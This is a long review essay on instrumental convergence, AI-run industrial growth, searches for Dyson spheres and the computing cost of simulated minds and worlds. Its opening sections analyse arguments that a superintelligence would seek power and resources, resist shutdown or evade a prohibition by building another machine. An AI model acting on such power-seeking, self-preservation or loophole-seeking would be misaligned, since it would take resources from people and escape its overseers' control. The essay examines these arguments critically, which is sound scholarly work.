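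He then tests the claim with decision theory. He imagines an agent, Sia, with desires drawn at random in a way that favours no possible world over another. In a one-off choice between two acts with different expected consequences, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, even if one of them is dismantling Jupiter. In a realistic decision with n options, she has at least a 1 in 2^(n−1) chance of choosing any given one.

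Gallow finds three biases. Sia tends to favour acts that leave less to chance, to keep her present desires, and to choose paths that offer more choices later. None of these is the same as a bias towards resources. In one of his examples, the bias towards later choices can make her play Russian roulette, which lets her choose again if she survives, rather than take a safe option that ends the game.

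A one-off choice is a poor test of whether an agent will gather resources, because resources are useful for later choices. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) models those later choices. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities the agent can give to different outcomes. If one position lets an agent do everything it could do from another, and also shift the probabilities a little further in any direction, then an agent that maximises expected utility will choose the stronger position unless it has no preferences at all. Energy and computing are plausible examples of resources that help in every direction, although Tarsney says that treating them this way takes "quite a bit of idealization".

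Most real choices involve trade-offs, and he proves that no measure of power can always predict which option an unknown agent will choose. For example, an agent facing ten equally likely outcomes might have to choose between eliminating one and raising the probability of one to a quarter, which leaves the other nine at a twelfth each.

| Agent | Chance of a good outcome after eliminating one | Chance of a good outcome after boosting one |
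|---|---|---|
| Hates one outcome, likes the other nine | 100% | 92% |
| Likes one outcome, hates the other nine | 11% | 25% |

The agents disagree about which position is better, so an observer needs to know something about their goals.

Tarsney finds instrumental convergence most informative when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, since being able to bring about almost anything would help achieve almost any goal. It is much less informative in a world of many strong rivals, where seeking power is risky. Bostrom makes his strongest claims about a singleton, a superintelligence with no serious opposition, and says that the possibility of powerful rivals complicates the reasoning in ways nobody fully understands. The argument therefore best supports the claim that an agent would convert a solar system into computers if it already controlled that system.

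Two other objections concern the logic of pursuing a goal. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's thesis needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and that two existing accounts don't support the conclusion that a superintelligence would be dangerous. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If so, a machine's goal might change before it finished a computer that took billions of years to build.

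### What training would produce

Nobody draws an AI's desires at random. The builders train it, and the dispute over the fourth premise is largely about what training does.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) describe modern AIs as grown rather than crafted. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a system performs well, without choosing or understanding what it will want. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training a system to succeed at hard tasks makes it behave as though it wants things, because steering persistently towards a target is a good way to succeed. They also argue that its wants will match its training only loosely. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for energy-rich food. People then invented sweeteners that satisfy the taste with almost no energy.

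On this account, a superintelligence could have many strange preferences, unlike the Riemann machine, and most of them could be easy to satisfy. If just one were open-ended, the superintelligence would still have a use for all the matter and energy it could reach, and people would die because it was using the resources they need to live. This could happen even if it understood human values perfectly, because it might not share them.

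Many people hope that a superintelligence that controlled the solar system would spare the Earth, since the Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky answered in a 2024 essay that a man with $170 billion doesn't give a stranger $77, the same fraction of his fortune. The comparison works only if the superintelligence is indifferent to people, because a billionaire who cared slightly about the stranger could easily give the $77. The disagreement therefore depends on whether training would leave the superintelligence with even a little concern for people.

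Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks an agent's other values would probably restrain it from taking everything useful to its goals. He points out that money would serve many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He argues that anyone predicting catastrophe must show that AI agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which is a much stronger claim than that they would find power useful. Known cases of training gone wrong fall far short of showing this. One simple system learned to collect keys when its designers wanted it to open chests.

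He also tried a version of the Riemann story on GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. He told it to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that language models don't interpret instructions as crudely and literally as the machine in the story does. It is much weaker evidence of how a system would act if it could gain by acting badly, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect a dangerous machine to know the right answer too.

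Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, for most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, keeping more options open tends to be the best policy. They conjectured that agents following such policies would accumulate resources at others' expense. Thorstad objects that the proof works by shuffling an agent's rewards among the outcomes and counting the results. He imagines replacing the state in which the agent is switched off with a large network of harmless states in which it counts sheep forever. By the same counting, most agents would now choose to count sheep. He argues that if this prediction seems absurd, counting outcomes can't show that agents would resist being switched off either. Similarly, he says, the number of possible crimes has little effect on the chance that a decent person will commit one.

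Designers might try to build in an aversion to expansion. Omohundro doubted that a simple prohibition would hold, because the system would still have its reasons for wanting what was forbidden. A system with a built-in revulsion against changing itself could build an improved copy, pass the work to an external assistant or hire someone else. Similarly, a machine forbidden to dismantle planets could design another machine that is allowed to. This works only if the aversion is limited to the machine's own actions. A system that disliked the outcome, whoever caused it, would have no reason to look for a loophole.

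Fear of losing control could also restrain a superintelligence. Bostrom notes that a singleton unsure of its own stability might avoid technologies that would help a rebellion. Self-copying probes that work unsupervised for billions of years seem like one such technology.

### Expansion without a single planner

Competition could turn a solar system into computers even if no one wanted that. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson modelled colonists spreading from star to star. Those who devote the most resources to speed and range reach new systems first, so their descendants dominate the frontier, even if most of the population would rather live comfortably and save resources. Hanson and three colleagues (2021) later modelled "grabby" civilisations, which keep expanding and visibly change the regions they take. A few of these could fill more space than a much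 larger number of civilisations that stayed at home.

This route needs only variation, inheritance and a frontier that nobody can police, so it doesn't depend on instrumental convergence or a maximiser. A government strong enough to control the colonists could stop the race.

Competition would lead to computronium if the competitors were themselves programs, though not in every case, since Hanson's frontier colonists would spend their matter on travel. Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy in which copies of human minds, running on computers, do nearly all the work. Such an economy adds workers by adding computers, so a firm that left available matter unused would be outcompeted by one that used it.

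Ordinary growth could have the same result if each owner kept adding collectors because the power they produced was worth more than they cost.

### How fast AI-run industry could grow

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought consider how fast physical industry could expand once AI can do all the thinking. They describe three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Next, robots replace the workers, and factories that build more robots and factories could double in number about once a year with roughly present-day physical technology. Finally, very small machines build things with atomic precision, and the doubling time might fall to weeks or days.

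Going from humanity's power use in 2015 to the Sun's full output takes about 44 doublings.

| Growth | Doubling time | Time to reach the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| Dyson's 1% a year | 70 years | 3,100 years |
| 3% a year | 23 years | 1,000 years |
| Robot factories | 1 year | 44 years |
| Atomically precise machines | 1 week | 10 months |

The last row especially is arithmetic rather than a forecast, because it ignores the time needed to travel between planets, take them apart and get rid of the heat. Even the third row assumes that robot factories never run short of ore, parts or building sites. The first stage is the best grounded, since human workers and factories already exist.

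Growth on Earth would hit a limit long before the forty-fourth doubling. After 13 doublings, industry would use about as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the planet. The waste heat would make the surface far too hot for people, so growth would have to stop, move into space or continue with no people living on the surface.

### Data centres in orbit

Some companies want to move computing into space for cheaper power. Google announced Project Suncatcher in November 2025 and plans to launch two prototype satellites carrying AI chips by early 2027. It estimates that a solar panel in the right orbit can produce up to eight times as much energy as one on the ground.

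In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million satellites as orbital data centres, which it described as a first step towards a Kardashev II civilisation. When it took over the AI company xAI the following month, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, described launching a million tonnes of satellites a year. At 100 kilowatts of computing per tonne, that would add 100 gigawatts annually. He also suggested that factories on the Moon might one day make it possible to add 1,000 terawatts a year.

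At a constant 100 gigawatts a year, launches would take 3.8 × 10^15 years to match the Sun's power output, or about 280,000 times the present age of the universe. The lunar factories would take 380 billion years. Humanity's power use in 2015 rated 0.72 on Sagan's version of the Kardashev scale, and adding 100 gigawatts would raise that rating by less than 0.001.

Only compound growth could close the gap, and 100 gigawatts would have to double about 52 times. The plans show that a company can have an ordinary commercial reason to start building computers around the Sun, but that reason lasts only as long as customers will pay for the next satellite.

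### Minds that turn inward

The futurist John Smart expects advanced civilisations to stop expanding. In *The Transcension Hypothesis* (2012), he argues that the most complex systems, from cells to brains to microchips, have used less and less space, time, energy and matter for each step of computation. He extends the trend to computers so dense that they resemble or become black holes. Minds in such machines would find the outside universe slow and uninteresting, and he expects every sufficiently advanced civilisation to leave it behind. The end state would still be a kind of computronium, but only a tiny amount of it.

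The trend toward denser computing doesn't show that total size will shrink. Transistors have shrunk while data centres have grown, because people bought more computing as it got cheaper. Heat is also a problem, since even a Jupiter brain would melt if it used the Sun's full output. A much smaller computer would have to run on far less power or erase very little information.

An inward-looking mind might also want outside matter. Bostrom describes an agent that cares only about its home planet but harvests distant stars to defend it, and a mind living in a very small computer could have the same reason to expand. Smart's argument requires every civilisation, and every faction that could launch a probe, to resist that reason, because one exception would be enough to start the competition Hanson describes.

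## What searches for star-sized machines have found

If many civilisations turned their stars into computers, astronomers should be able to detect the waste heat from some of those computers. An AI that had replaced its makers and done the same would be just as easy to detect.

### The signature

If a swarm blocks a fraction γ of the light of a star with power L, the star appears to shine at only (1 − γ)L, and the swarm emits γL in the infrared. A dimmed star looks like an ordinary star further away, so astronomers need to know its distance to tell that it is dimmed. The Gaia satellite has measured distances to more than a billion stars.

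The colour of the glow depends on the swarm's temperature. A black body's brightest wavelength in microns is about 2,900 divided by its temperature in kelvins.

| Design | Temperature | Brightest at |
|---|---|---|
| Small, hot shell | 1,000 K | 2.9 microns |
| Shell at the Earth's distance from the Sun | 394 K | 7.4 microns |
| Dyson's biosphere | 277 K | 10 microns |
| Bradbury's superconducting layer | 77 K | 38 microns |
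| Sandberg's largest shell | 6 K | 480 microns |

Only the outermost complete layer of a finished Matrioshka brain would be visible, so it would look like a single cold sphere. Astronomers could not tell from its glow whether it held computers or farmland.

Dust around a star also absorbs light and gives it off again in the infrared. Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), in *Project Hephaistos – II*, point out that their model of a partial Dyson sphere is identical to a standard model of a thin disk of dust. Dyson had expected such confusion and, according to Wright, thought astronomers would need some other trace of technology to tell the two apart.

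### Complete spheres and whole galaxies

Astronomers observe the mid-infrared best from above the atmosphere, and by Wright's count only three satellites, IRAS, AKARI and WISE, have mapped the whole sky at these wavelengths. Richard Carrigan made the first thorough search with IRAS. He compared the spectra of about 11,000 infrared sources with those of black bodies at 100 to 600 K. IRAS could have detected a complete sphere around a Sun-like star within about 1,000 light-years, a region with around a million such stars. Very few sources matched, and all of those were ambiguous.

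In 2015 Roger Griffith and colleagues used WISE to look for galaxies full of Dyson spheres. Among about 100,000 galaxies, they found none that turned more than 85 per cent of its starlight into mid-infrared heat, and only 50 whose glow was consistent with turning more than half of it into such heat. Heavy star formation can produce a similar glow by warming a galaxy's dust.

A galaxy could contain a great many machines and still pass this test. Lacki (2016), in *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist*, estimates that about 97 per cent of our galaxy's starlight comes from stars brighter than the Sun. A civilisation could enclose all the rest, roughly nine stars in ten, and convert only about 3 per cent of that light. The bright stars are also the hardest to enclose. Lacki calculates that a sphere of habitats around a red giant could need as much material as a thousand Jupiters, about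 the mass of the star itself. Thin collectors would need far less.

Lacki therefore considered a different design, in which a civilisation fills its whole galaxy with artificial dust. The grains would absorb starlight like tiny antennas and could carry microscopic computers. The dust would hide the galaxy completely, and its outer surface would be so large that it would cool to within about one kelvin of the background radiation. The Planck satellite had already mapped that radiation, so Lacki checked its catalogue of microwave sources. None of the sources at 100 gigahertz had the right spectrum. This rules out a shrouded galaxy as bright as the Milky Way within about 2.3 billion light-years, a region that contains about three million galaxies.

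### Seven stars out of five million

Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala University in Sweden, looks for partial Dyson spheres around individual stars. In 2022 the team examined more than 100 million stars and measured how many gave off more infrared than expected. They concluded that at most about one star in 100,000 could have a sphere of the types easiest to detect, which would still allow a million in a galaxy of 100 billion stars.

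The 2024 search examined stars one by one. Suazo and colleagues took 265 ordinary stars and calculated how each would look if a sphere at 100 to 700 K covered 10 to 90 per cent of it, which gave 220,745 models. They compared real stars with these models and kept the stars that matched one to within 0.2 magnitudes, or about 20 per cent in brightness.

| Step | Stars left |
|---|---|
| Within about 1,000 light-years | about 5 million |
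| Clean detections at both 12 and 22 microns | about 320,000 |
| Good match to a model sphere | 11,243 |
| Not inside a dusty nebula | 5,732 |
| No sign of youth, variability or bad data | 5,137 |
| Strong enough infrared signal | 368 |
| Passed inspection by eye | 7 |

Of the 361 stars that failed the last step, 328 had infrared light mixed with that of a neighbouring source.

The seven remaining candidates, labelled A to G, are all M dwarfs, the small, dim red stars that are the most common kind in the galaxy. The Dyson spheres that best fit the data would have temperatures of 100 to 275 K and cover up to about 16 per cent of the star. Suazo and colleagues found no natural explanation that clearly worked, but said it was premature to conclude that any of the seven had a Dyson sphere.

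### Galaxies behind the stars

In WISE images, a point of light spreads over about 6 arcseconds at 12 microns and about 12 arcseconds at 22 microns (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), so a galaxy almost directly behind a star would merge with it. The most likely source of confusion is hot dust-obscured galaxies, in which a giant black hole heats the thick dust around it. These galaxies are faint in visible light but bright at 12 and 22 microns, so one behind an M dwarf would look much like a partial Dyson sphere.

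This may also help explain why all the candidates are M dwarfs. Candidates D and E give off at most about 3 per cent as much light as the Sun. A galaxy that added 10 per cent to the light of one of them would add only 0.3 per cent to the light of a Sun-like star at the same distance, which is too little for the search to detect.

Suazo and colleagues had estimated that chance alignments with background galaxies would affect about two stars in their sample. Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2024), in *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates*, argued that such alignments could account for all seven candidates. They used a density of background galaxies about 27 times higher, which would give around sixty alignments for the same number of stars and search area. Neither estimate is precise enough to determine what any particular star is, but seven alignments would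 not be surprising.

Ren and colleagues also found radio sources close to A, B and G. M dwarfs rarely emit steady, detectable radio waves, but galaxies with active black holes often do. In *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidate G* (2025), the same three astronomers identified the source near G as an active galaxy more than five arcseconds from the star. They detected no radio waves from the star itself.

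Young stars often have warm dust around them, which could also have explained the infrared signals. In *Project Hephaistos – III*, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) took spectra of stars A and D and of three more stars, H, I and J, whose infrared signals had been too weak for the original list. All five looked like ordinary mature M dwarfs. Only star I showed the hydrogen emission typical of young stars, and it was weak enough to come from normal stellar activity.

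In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) checked whether the infrared light was centred on the stars. C's infrared centre at 12 microns was 3.7 arcseconds from the star but only 0.4 arcseconds from a faint galaxy. B's infrared centre was also far from the star and close to the radio source. They found no clear contamination for D or I.

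The James Webb Space Telescope then observed D and E. In *Project Hephaistos – IV*, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) reported a second source about one arcsecond from each star. Neither source could be a sphere, because a sphere at the fitted temperature would be at most a hundredth of an arcsecond across, too small for the telescope to separate from its star. Spectra confirmed that both sources were distant galaxies. At 15 microns, the star supplied only about 2 per cent of D's light and 10 per cent of E's.

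| Candidate | Main evidence | Background galaxy? |
|---|---|---|
| D, E | Webb images and spectra | confirmed |
| G | high-resolution radio images | confirmed |
| B, C | infrared centred away from the star | very likely |
| A | radio source about 1.3 arcseconds away | likely |
| F, H, J | weak or conflicting signs | unclear |
| I | nothing clear | unclear |

Candidate D had the smallest shift of any candidate in the archival study, yet it has a galaxy behind it. The lack of a clear shift for candidate I is therefore only weak evidence that it has no background galaxy. Candidate F is the only one of the original seven without a confirmed or likely background galaxy, and no result so far favours a Dyson sphere around any of the ten.

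### What the searches would miss

| Search | Would detect | Would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Carrigan, IRAS | bright spheres at 100–600 K | colder spheres and thin swarms |
| Griffith and colleagues, WISE | galaxies that turn over 85% of their starlight into mid-infrared | galaxies with fewer or much colder machines |
| Lacki, Planck | whole galaxies shrouded at about 3 K | machines around single stars |
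| Suazo and colleagues, Gaia and WISE | spheres at 100–700 K covering 10–90% of a star | complete, very thin, very hot or very cold spheres |

The outer layers of Bradbury's mature Matrioshka brain, at 77 K or below, are colder than the temperature ranges searched by Carrigan and by Suazo and colleagues. A galaxy full of machines at 20 K would be even harder to recognise, because dust in ordinary galaxies is about as cold and already absorbs around half of the visible and ultraviolet light in those galaxies. Builders short of material might instead prefer small shells at 1,000 K or more, above the 700 K limit of the 2024 search by Suazo and colleagues.

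Thin swarms are also easy to miss. A swarm that caught 1 per cent of the Sun's light would supply about 200 billion times the power humanity used in 2015, but Suazo and colleagues modelled only swarms that catch at least 10 per cent of their star's light.

A machine powered by fusion or a black hole would have no ordinary star to dim, so the 2024 search would have excluded it by starting from visible stars. Carrigan started from infrared sources and could have found such a machine if it was warm and bright enough. A swarm that beamed most of its energy away as a laser would dim its star without emitting a matching amount of infrared.

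The 2024 search of five million stars could also have missed a real sphere that was too faint at 22 microns or had a bright neighbour. Suazo and colleagues rejected stars whose brightness varied, which would exclude a swarm with pieces large enough to make its star flicker.

### What finding nothing supports

If 3/N of all galaxies held a machine that a survey could detect, a survey of N galaxies would have about a 5 per cent chance of finding none. When a survey does find none, the true share is therefore probably smaller than 3/N. For Lacki's three million galaxies, that limit is one in a million. By Ord's figures, the observable universe holds more than 400 billion galaxies, so up to about 400,000 of them could still be shrouded. Lacki combines this result with other searches and concludes that galaxy-spanning societies essentially do not exist in the observable universe, which may be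 true, but the count alone doesn't establish it.

When machines are rare, f is roughly a product of four numbers:

f ≈ c × b × t × v

Here c is the average number of civilisations per galaxy, b is the share of civilisations that ever build such a machine, t is the share of those builders whose machine was running when the light left, and v is the share of machines that the survey could detect. Finding nothing limits only the product of these numbers, f. If t and v are both 1, f is 10^-6 whether there is one civilisation per million galaxies and every civilisation builds a machine, or there is one civilisation in every galaxy and one in a million builds a machine. We couldn't distinguish these two cases with a larger survey of the same kind.

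Choosing between them requires other assumptions. If b is Dyson's figure of one society in a million, and t and v are still 1, Lacki's limit implies fewer than about one civilisation per galaxy. But such a society might build something other than a shroud around a whole galaxy, so b for that design could be far lower.

Lacki doubts that b could be zero through choice. Some societies might decide not to expand, but a ban would have to hold among unrelated species for billions of years. This is a good objection to explanations that depend on shared preferences, but it has less force if the obstacle is physical. If self-copying factories or travel between stars proved impractical, every civilisation would run into the same problem without any agreement.

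Timing could also keep f low. Light from the edge of Lacki's survey is about two billion years old, so anything built there since it left would be invisible to us. A civilisation that spread at 99 per cent of light speed from a billion light-years away would reach us only about ten million years after its first light did, ignoring cosmic expansion, and astronomers would have to be looking during that short period. Lacki's later work also suggests that collisions would soon grind an abandoned swarm to dust. Light delay can't explain a failure to find machines around the Hephaistos stars, because their light is at most about 1,000 years old.

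The last factor, v, covers civilisations that are hard to see. They might be waiting for the universe to cool, have moved into tiny, dense computers, or run machines too cold for the searches so far to detect. These explanations are difficult to test, and Lacki's objection about shared preferences applies to them too.

The absence therefore counts against the view that civilisations are common and usually build large, warm machines early in their history. It is much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would want, because c could be so small that nobody within range has ever built one. Evidence about the separate factors would help more than another survey that finds nothing. Signs of simple life on many planets would make it harder to explain the absence by saying that life rarely starts. A radio signal from an old civilisation whose star showed no unusual infrared emission would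 be direct evidence that some civilisations survive without enclosing their stars.

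## What simulating minds and worlds would cost

How many minds and simulated worlds a star-sized computer could run depends on how much of each world it has to compute. It could run the minds and only sketch their surroundings, much as a video game does, or it could compute a whole planet or universe in physical detail and let the minds arise from the simulated atoms. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) estimates that simulating one human mind takes 10^15 to 10^20 operations per second, and that simulating every atom in the observable universe takes more than 10^80. Even 10^80 is very low, since it allows only about one operation per particle per second.

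### One brain

Nobody has run a human mind on a computer, so all estimates of the computing power needed are indirect. *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003) quotes two. The roboticist Hans Moravec started with the computing a program needs to enhance contrast as the retina does, then scaled up to the whole brain and got about 10^14 operations per second. The other estimate multiplies the number of synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, by how often they fire, and gives 10^16 to 10^17 operations per second.

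For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. He gave the most weight to estimates based on modelling the brain's mechanisms, which suggest that 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second would be enough to match it. He thought 10^15 was more likely than not to suffice, and put the chance of needing more than 10^21 at under 10 per cent. Another method uses the Landauer limit, under which a brain running on 20 W at body temperature can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. Carlsmith doubted that matching the brain would take more operations per second than this ceiling, though he didn't consider the method conclusive.

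The range is wide mainly because nobody knows which biological details matter. If a synapse only passes on a signal of a certain strength, a few operations can represent each signal. If the chemistry inside the synapse also does calculations, each signal might take thousands. Moravec's method has a different weakness, which is that the retina may not be typical of the brain.

The estimates also measure different things. Carlsmith estimated how much computing would be enough to do everything a brain can do, using any software. Bostrom assumed that simulating a person would require copying the brain's processes, perhaps down to individual synapses. A program that matched human abilities in some other way might need far less computing, but it might not be the kind of mind Bostrom meant.

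More recently, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information per second. *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, an essay defending Bostrom, suggests on this basis that experience may take little computation to simulate. But the size of an output is a poor guide to the computation needed to produce it. A chess program can perform billions of operations to choose a move that carries about five bits.

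### All of human mental history

Bostrom used his range to price an ancestor simulation. He assumed that 100 billion people had lived for an average of 50 years, with 30 million seconds in a year:

10^11 × 50 × 3 × 10^7 = 1.5 × 10^20 seconds of human life

The table multiplies this by three estimates for a brain. The last column shows how long the computation would take on a planet-sized computer that performs 10^42 operations per second, a figure Bostrom took from Bradbury.

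| Operations per brain per second | Total operations | Time on the planet-sized computer |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 1.5 × 10^34 | 15 nanoseconds |
| 10^17 | 1.5 × 10^37 | 15 microseconds |
| 10^21 | 1.5 × 10^41 | 0.15 seconds |

Bostrom gives the total as 10^33 to 10^36 operations, which is 15 times too low. He also writes that the simulation would take less than a millionth of the computer's power for one second, but at 10^17 operations per second per brain, it would take 15 millionths. His conclusion would hold even if the error were much larger.

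The planet-sized computer is a bigger assumption. If each of its operations erased one bit at 1,000 K, it would produce about 10^22 W of heat, nearly three times what a surface the size of Jupiter's could radiate at that temperature. The computer would therefore need extra radiators or mostly reversible logic.

Simulating the minds doesn't require such a machine, though. At the Rubin data centre's peak efficiency, 1.5 × 10^34 operations would use as much energy as humanity did in two years at the 2015 rate, and 1.5 × 10^37 would use 2,000 years' worth. The Sun emits the larger amount in about three milliseconds. These figures cover only low-precision arithmetic and leave out memory, and nobody has the software or the brain data that the simulation would need.

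It also leaves out the world around the minds. Bostrom treats the computation needed for the senses as negligible because they carry at most about 10^8 bits per second, a millionth of his lowest figure for the brain, 10^14 operations per second. But a simulator also has to compute those bits. If each bit took a million operations, a person's surroundings would take as much computation as a mind at that lowest figure.

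### Filling in detail where someone looks

Bostrom accepts that simulating the universe down to the quantum level is infeasible without new physics. He argues that a simulation only has to keep the people inside from noticing anything wrong. It could leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and store distant objects in highly compressed form. Everyday objects in inhabited places might need continuous simulation, but the simulator could add microscopic detail when someone used a microscope. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) compares this to video games that draw only what a player can see and create new terrain as the player explores.

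The invented details have to agree with each other. If scientists drill two ice cores side by side, ten years apart, the layers must match each other and fit the volcanic eruptions recorded in historical documents. Game developers solve the easy part of this problem with a fixed formula that always produces the same terrain at the same coordinates, so the program can delete a place and rebuild it later. The simulator would also have to store whatever people changed or wrote down.

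A simulator could probably store humanity's records, which come to at most about 10^25 bits by the estimates in Centauri Dreams. Even if each bit took a billion operations to invent, the total would be 10^34 operations, close to the lowest estimate for simulating the minds. Inventing details consistent with everything already on record could be much harder. If the simulator had to search by trial and error, each extra bit could double the work. It could avoid the search by computing more of the hidden world in advance, but it would then save less computation.

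Chaos makes it difficult to leave small details out of a simulation. In a chaotic system such as the atmosphere, small differences grow until they change large events. A disturbance that keeps doubling in size grows from a millimetre to a thousand kilometres in 30 doublings, so a simulation without the smallest eddies would soon have different weather from a world that included them. This is a serious problem for replaying the actual past, but a much smaller one if any plausible history will do. Bostrom's argument allows for variations on history, and people in the simulation would have no other version of the weather to compare with their own.

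Instrument readings are harder to fake than what people see, because instruments make lasting records of microscopic events, often when nobody is watching. The simulator could wait to generate an earthquake recording until someone opened the file, but recordings from hundreds of stations would then have to agree. Bostrom suggests that the simulator could track what everyone believes and anticipate each observation. If it made a mistake, it could edit the memories of anyone who noticed, or rewind the simulation a few seconds and run it again. He doesn't separately estimate how much computation this tracking and correction would take.

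Bostrom makes an exception for computers. People can check their results, so the simulator might have to represent them down to individual logic elements. In 2003 he considered the extra computation negligible, but he noted that machines might eventually take more computation to simulate than brains. At 10^14 operations per second per brain, eight billion brains need 8 × 10^23 operations per second. About 570 Rubin data centres would match that at their peak rate, or 570,000 if a brain needs 10^17. Simulating every transistor in the data centres would multiply the computation needed for them by 30 to 3,000, though the simulator could run the same programs directly on its own hardware.

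Some quantum systems appear too complex for classical computers to simulate. Vidal and colleagues describe a 2017 result by Zohar Ringel and Dmitry Kovrizhin, who found that the computing resources needed to simulate a certain quantum effect grow exponentially. Since nature produces the effect, this could be evidence that we don't live in a simulation on a classical computer. Bostrom replies that the simulators could use quantum computers or fake the measurements. Faking them would become harder if the simulated people built large quantum computers, which could factor very large numbers. The factors are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to find on a classical computer.

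### A planet or a universe in full detail

Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, calculated how much energy a simulation would need if it did compute the physics. He used the Bekenstein bound to find the most information that the Earth or the visible universe could contain. He then multiplied the number of bits by the Landauer limit at 2.7 K to get the minimum energy needed to encode them.

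| Simulation | Smallest detail | Bits | Energy to encode them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible universe | 1.6 × 10^-35 m | 3.5 × 10^124 | 8.9 × 10^101 J |
| Earth, full detail | 1.6 × 10^-35 m | 9.8 × 10^74 | 2.55 × 10^52 J |
| Earth, low resolution | 1.2 × 10^-23 m | 1.65 × 10^51 | 4.3 × 10^28 J |

The smallest detail in the first two rows is the Planck length, far smaller than anything experiments can measure. Encoding the visible universe at that scale would take about 3 × 10^30 times the energy it contains. Encoding the Earth would take the energy from converting roughly the mass of a globular cluster, a ball of hundreds of thousands of stars. Vazza expects the simulation to need that much energy again at every time step.

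Vazza based the low-resolution case on neutrinos, particles that pass through rock almost unhindered. The most energetic one detected so far had about 10^17 electronvolts, which corresponds to a wavelength of 1.2 × 10^-23 m. He argues that a coarser simulation would conflict with such observations. Encoding this version of the Earth would take only as much energy as the Sun emits in two minutes, but following the neutrino would take about 2.4 × 10^31 time steps for each simulated second. Even a black hole working at Lloyd's limits would need between 1.3 million and 100 million years to compute that second. (Vazza prints 14 million years for the lower figure, but his 4.2 × 10^13 seconds is 1.3 million years.) Parallel processing wouldn't help, because the processors would have to share the same energy.

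If the time steps could be as long as 10^-20 s, roughly the shortest interval anyone has measured in a laboratory, his processing rates would cut the wait to between a few minutes and a few hours, which is still slower than real time. People inside a simulation wouldn't notice how slowly it ran, but its owners might not want to wait. With the shorter steps, simulating an 80-year life would take at least 3 × 10^15 years.

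Vazza's information estimates are also very high. The Earth has about 10^50 atoms, so his full-detail case allows nearly 10^25 bits per atom. For ordinary matter, the Bekenstein bound is too loose to indicate how much information a simulation needs. At 2.7 K, erasing the 10^90 bits that Lloyd estimated for all the universe's matter and radiation would take only about a ten-thousandth of the energy in the visible universe. Vazza accepts that fewer bits might be enough, but doubts that the number could be cut by several orders of magnitude without introducing errors.

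Counting the full energy again at every step assumes that the computer erases all its bits each time. Vazza cites ordinary logic and error correction as reasons for this. With Bennett's reversible method, only the errors would need erasing, though the black hole would not compute any faster.

The main objection is that nobody proposed simulating the Earth this way. In *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, a commentary on Vazza's paper, Edge and Brown (2026) argue that Bostrom's simulation has to produce consistent experiences, not a complete physical world. Bostrom makes the same reply in the FAQ. On this view, the simulator could choose a plausible time, direction and energy for a neutrino and write those into the detector's data, without following the neutrino through the planet.

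Vazza briefly considers simulating only people's brains, but says that once those people started doing experiments, a shared, consistent world would soon require a model of the Earth down to very small scales. Edge and Brown object that he asserts this without showing it. He gives no calculation, but keeping all the experiments consistent would take some resources, and Edge and Brown don't calculate how much either. Vazza's figures therefore make a strong case against computing a whole planet from its smallest parts, but they don't show what resources a convincing imitation would need.

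### If the simulators' physics is different

Vazza's limits apply only if the simulators live under physical laws like ours. He also generated a million imaginary universes with the same laws but different values for six constants, including the speed of light and the strength of gravity. He then looked for those in which the low-resolution Earth could run in real time on about the power of a nuclear reactor, adjusted for each universe's own scales. Many combinations worked, but their constants differed from ours by orders of magnitude. He did not examine whether life could exist in any of these universes.

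The simulators' universe might also have entirely different physical laws. Vazza compares us to conscious characters in the video game Pac-Man, who could never work out from their maze that the programmers' world had gravity or a third dimension. Bostrom agrees that the simulators' physics might allow much more powerful computers. He still thinks we would be unlikely to be in a fully detailed simulation, because the same computing power could run a vastly larger number of simplified ones.

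This reply is relevant only to whether we are in a simulation. A superintelligence in our universe that wanted to simulate other worlds would have to work within our physics.

### Looking for a grid

Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012), in *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, looked for traces that a simulation might leave. Physicists who study the strong nuclear force already use a grid of points to simulate regions of space a few femtometres wide (1 fm = 10^-15 m), about the size of an atomic nucleus. Beane and colleagues suggested that our descendants might simulate a whole universe the same way.

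The number of operations needed grows roughly in proportion to L^5/b^6, where L is the width of the region and b is the distance between grid points. Widening the region from five femtometres to one metre would multiply the work by 3 × 10^71. Even if the small region took only 10^14 operations, which is far fewer than it takes in practice, the larger one would need over 10^85, Bostrom's total for all the stars a civilisation could reach. Beane and colleagues projected simulations of large regions by assuming that computing power would keep growing exponentially.

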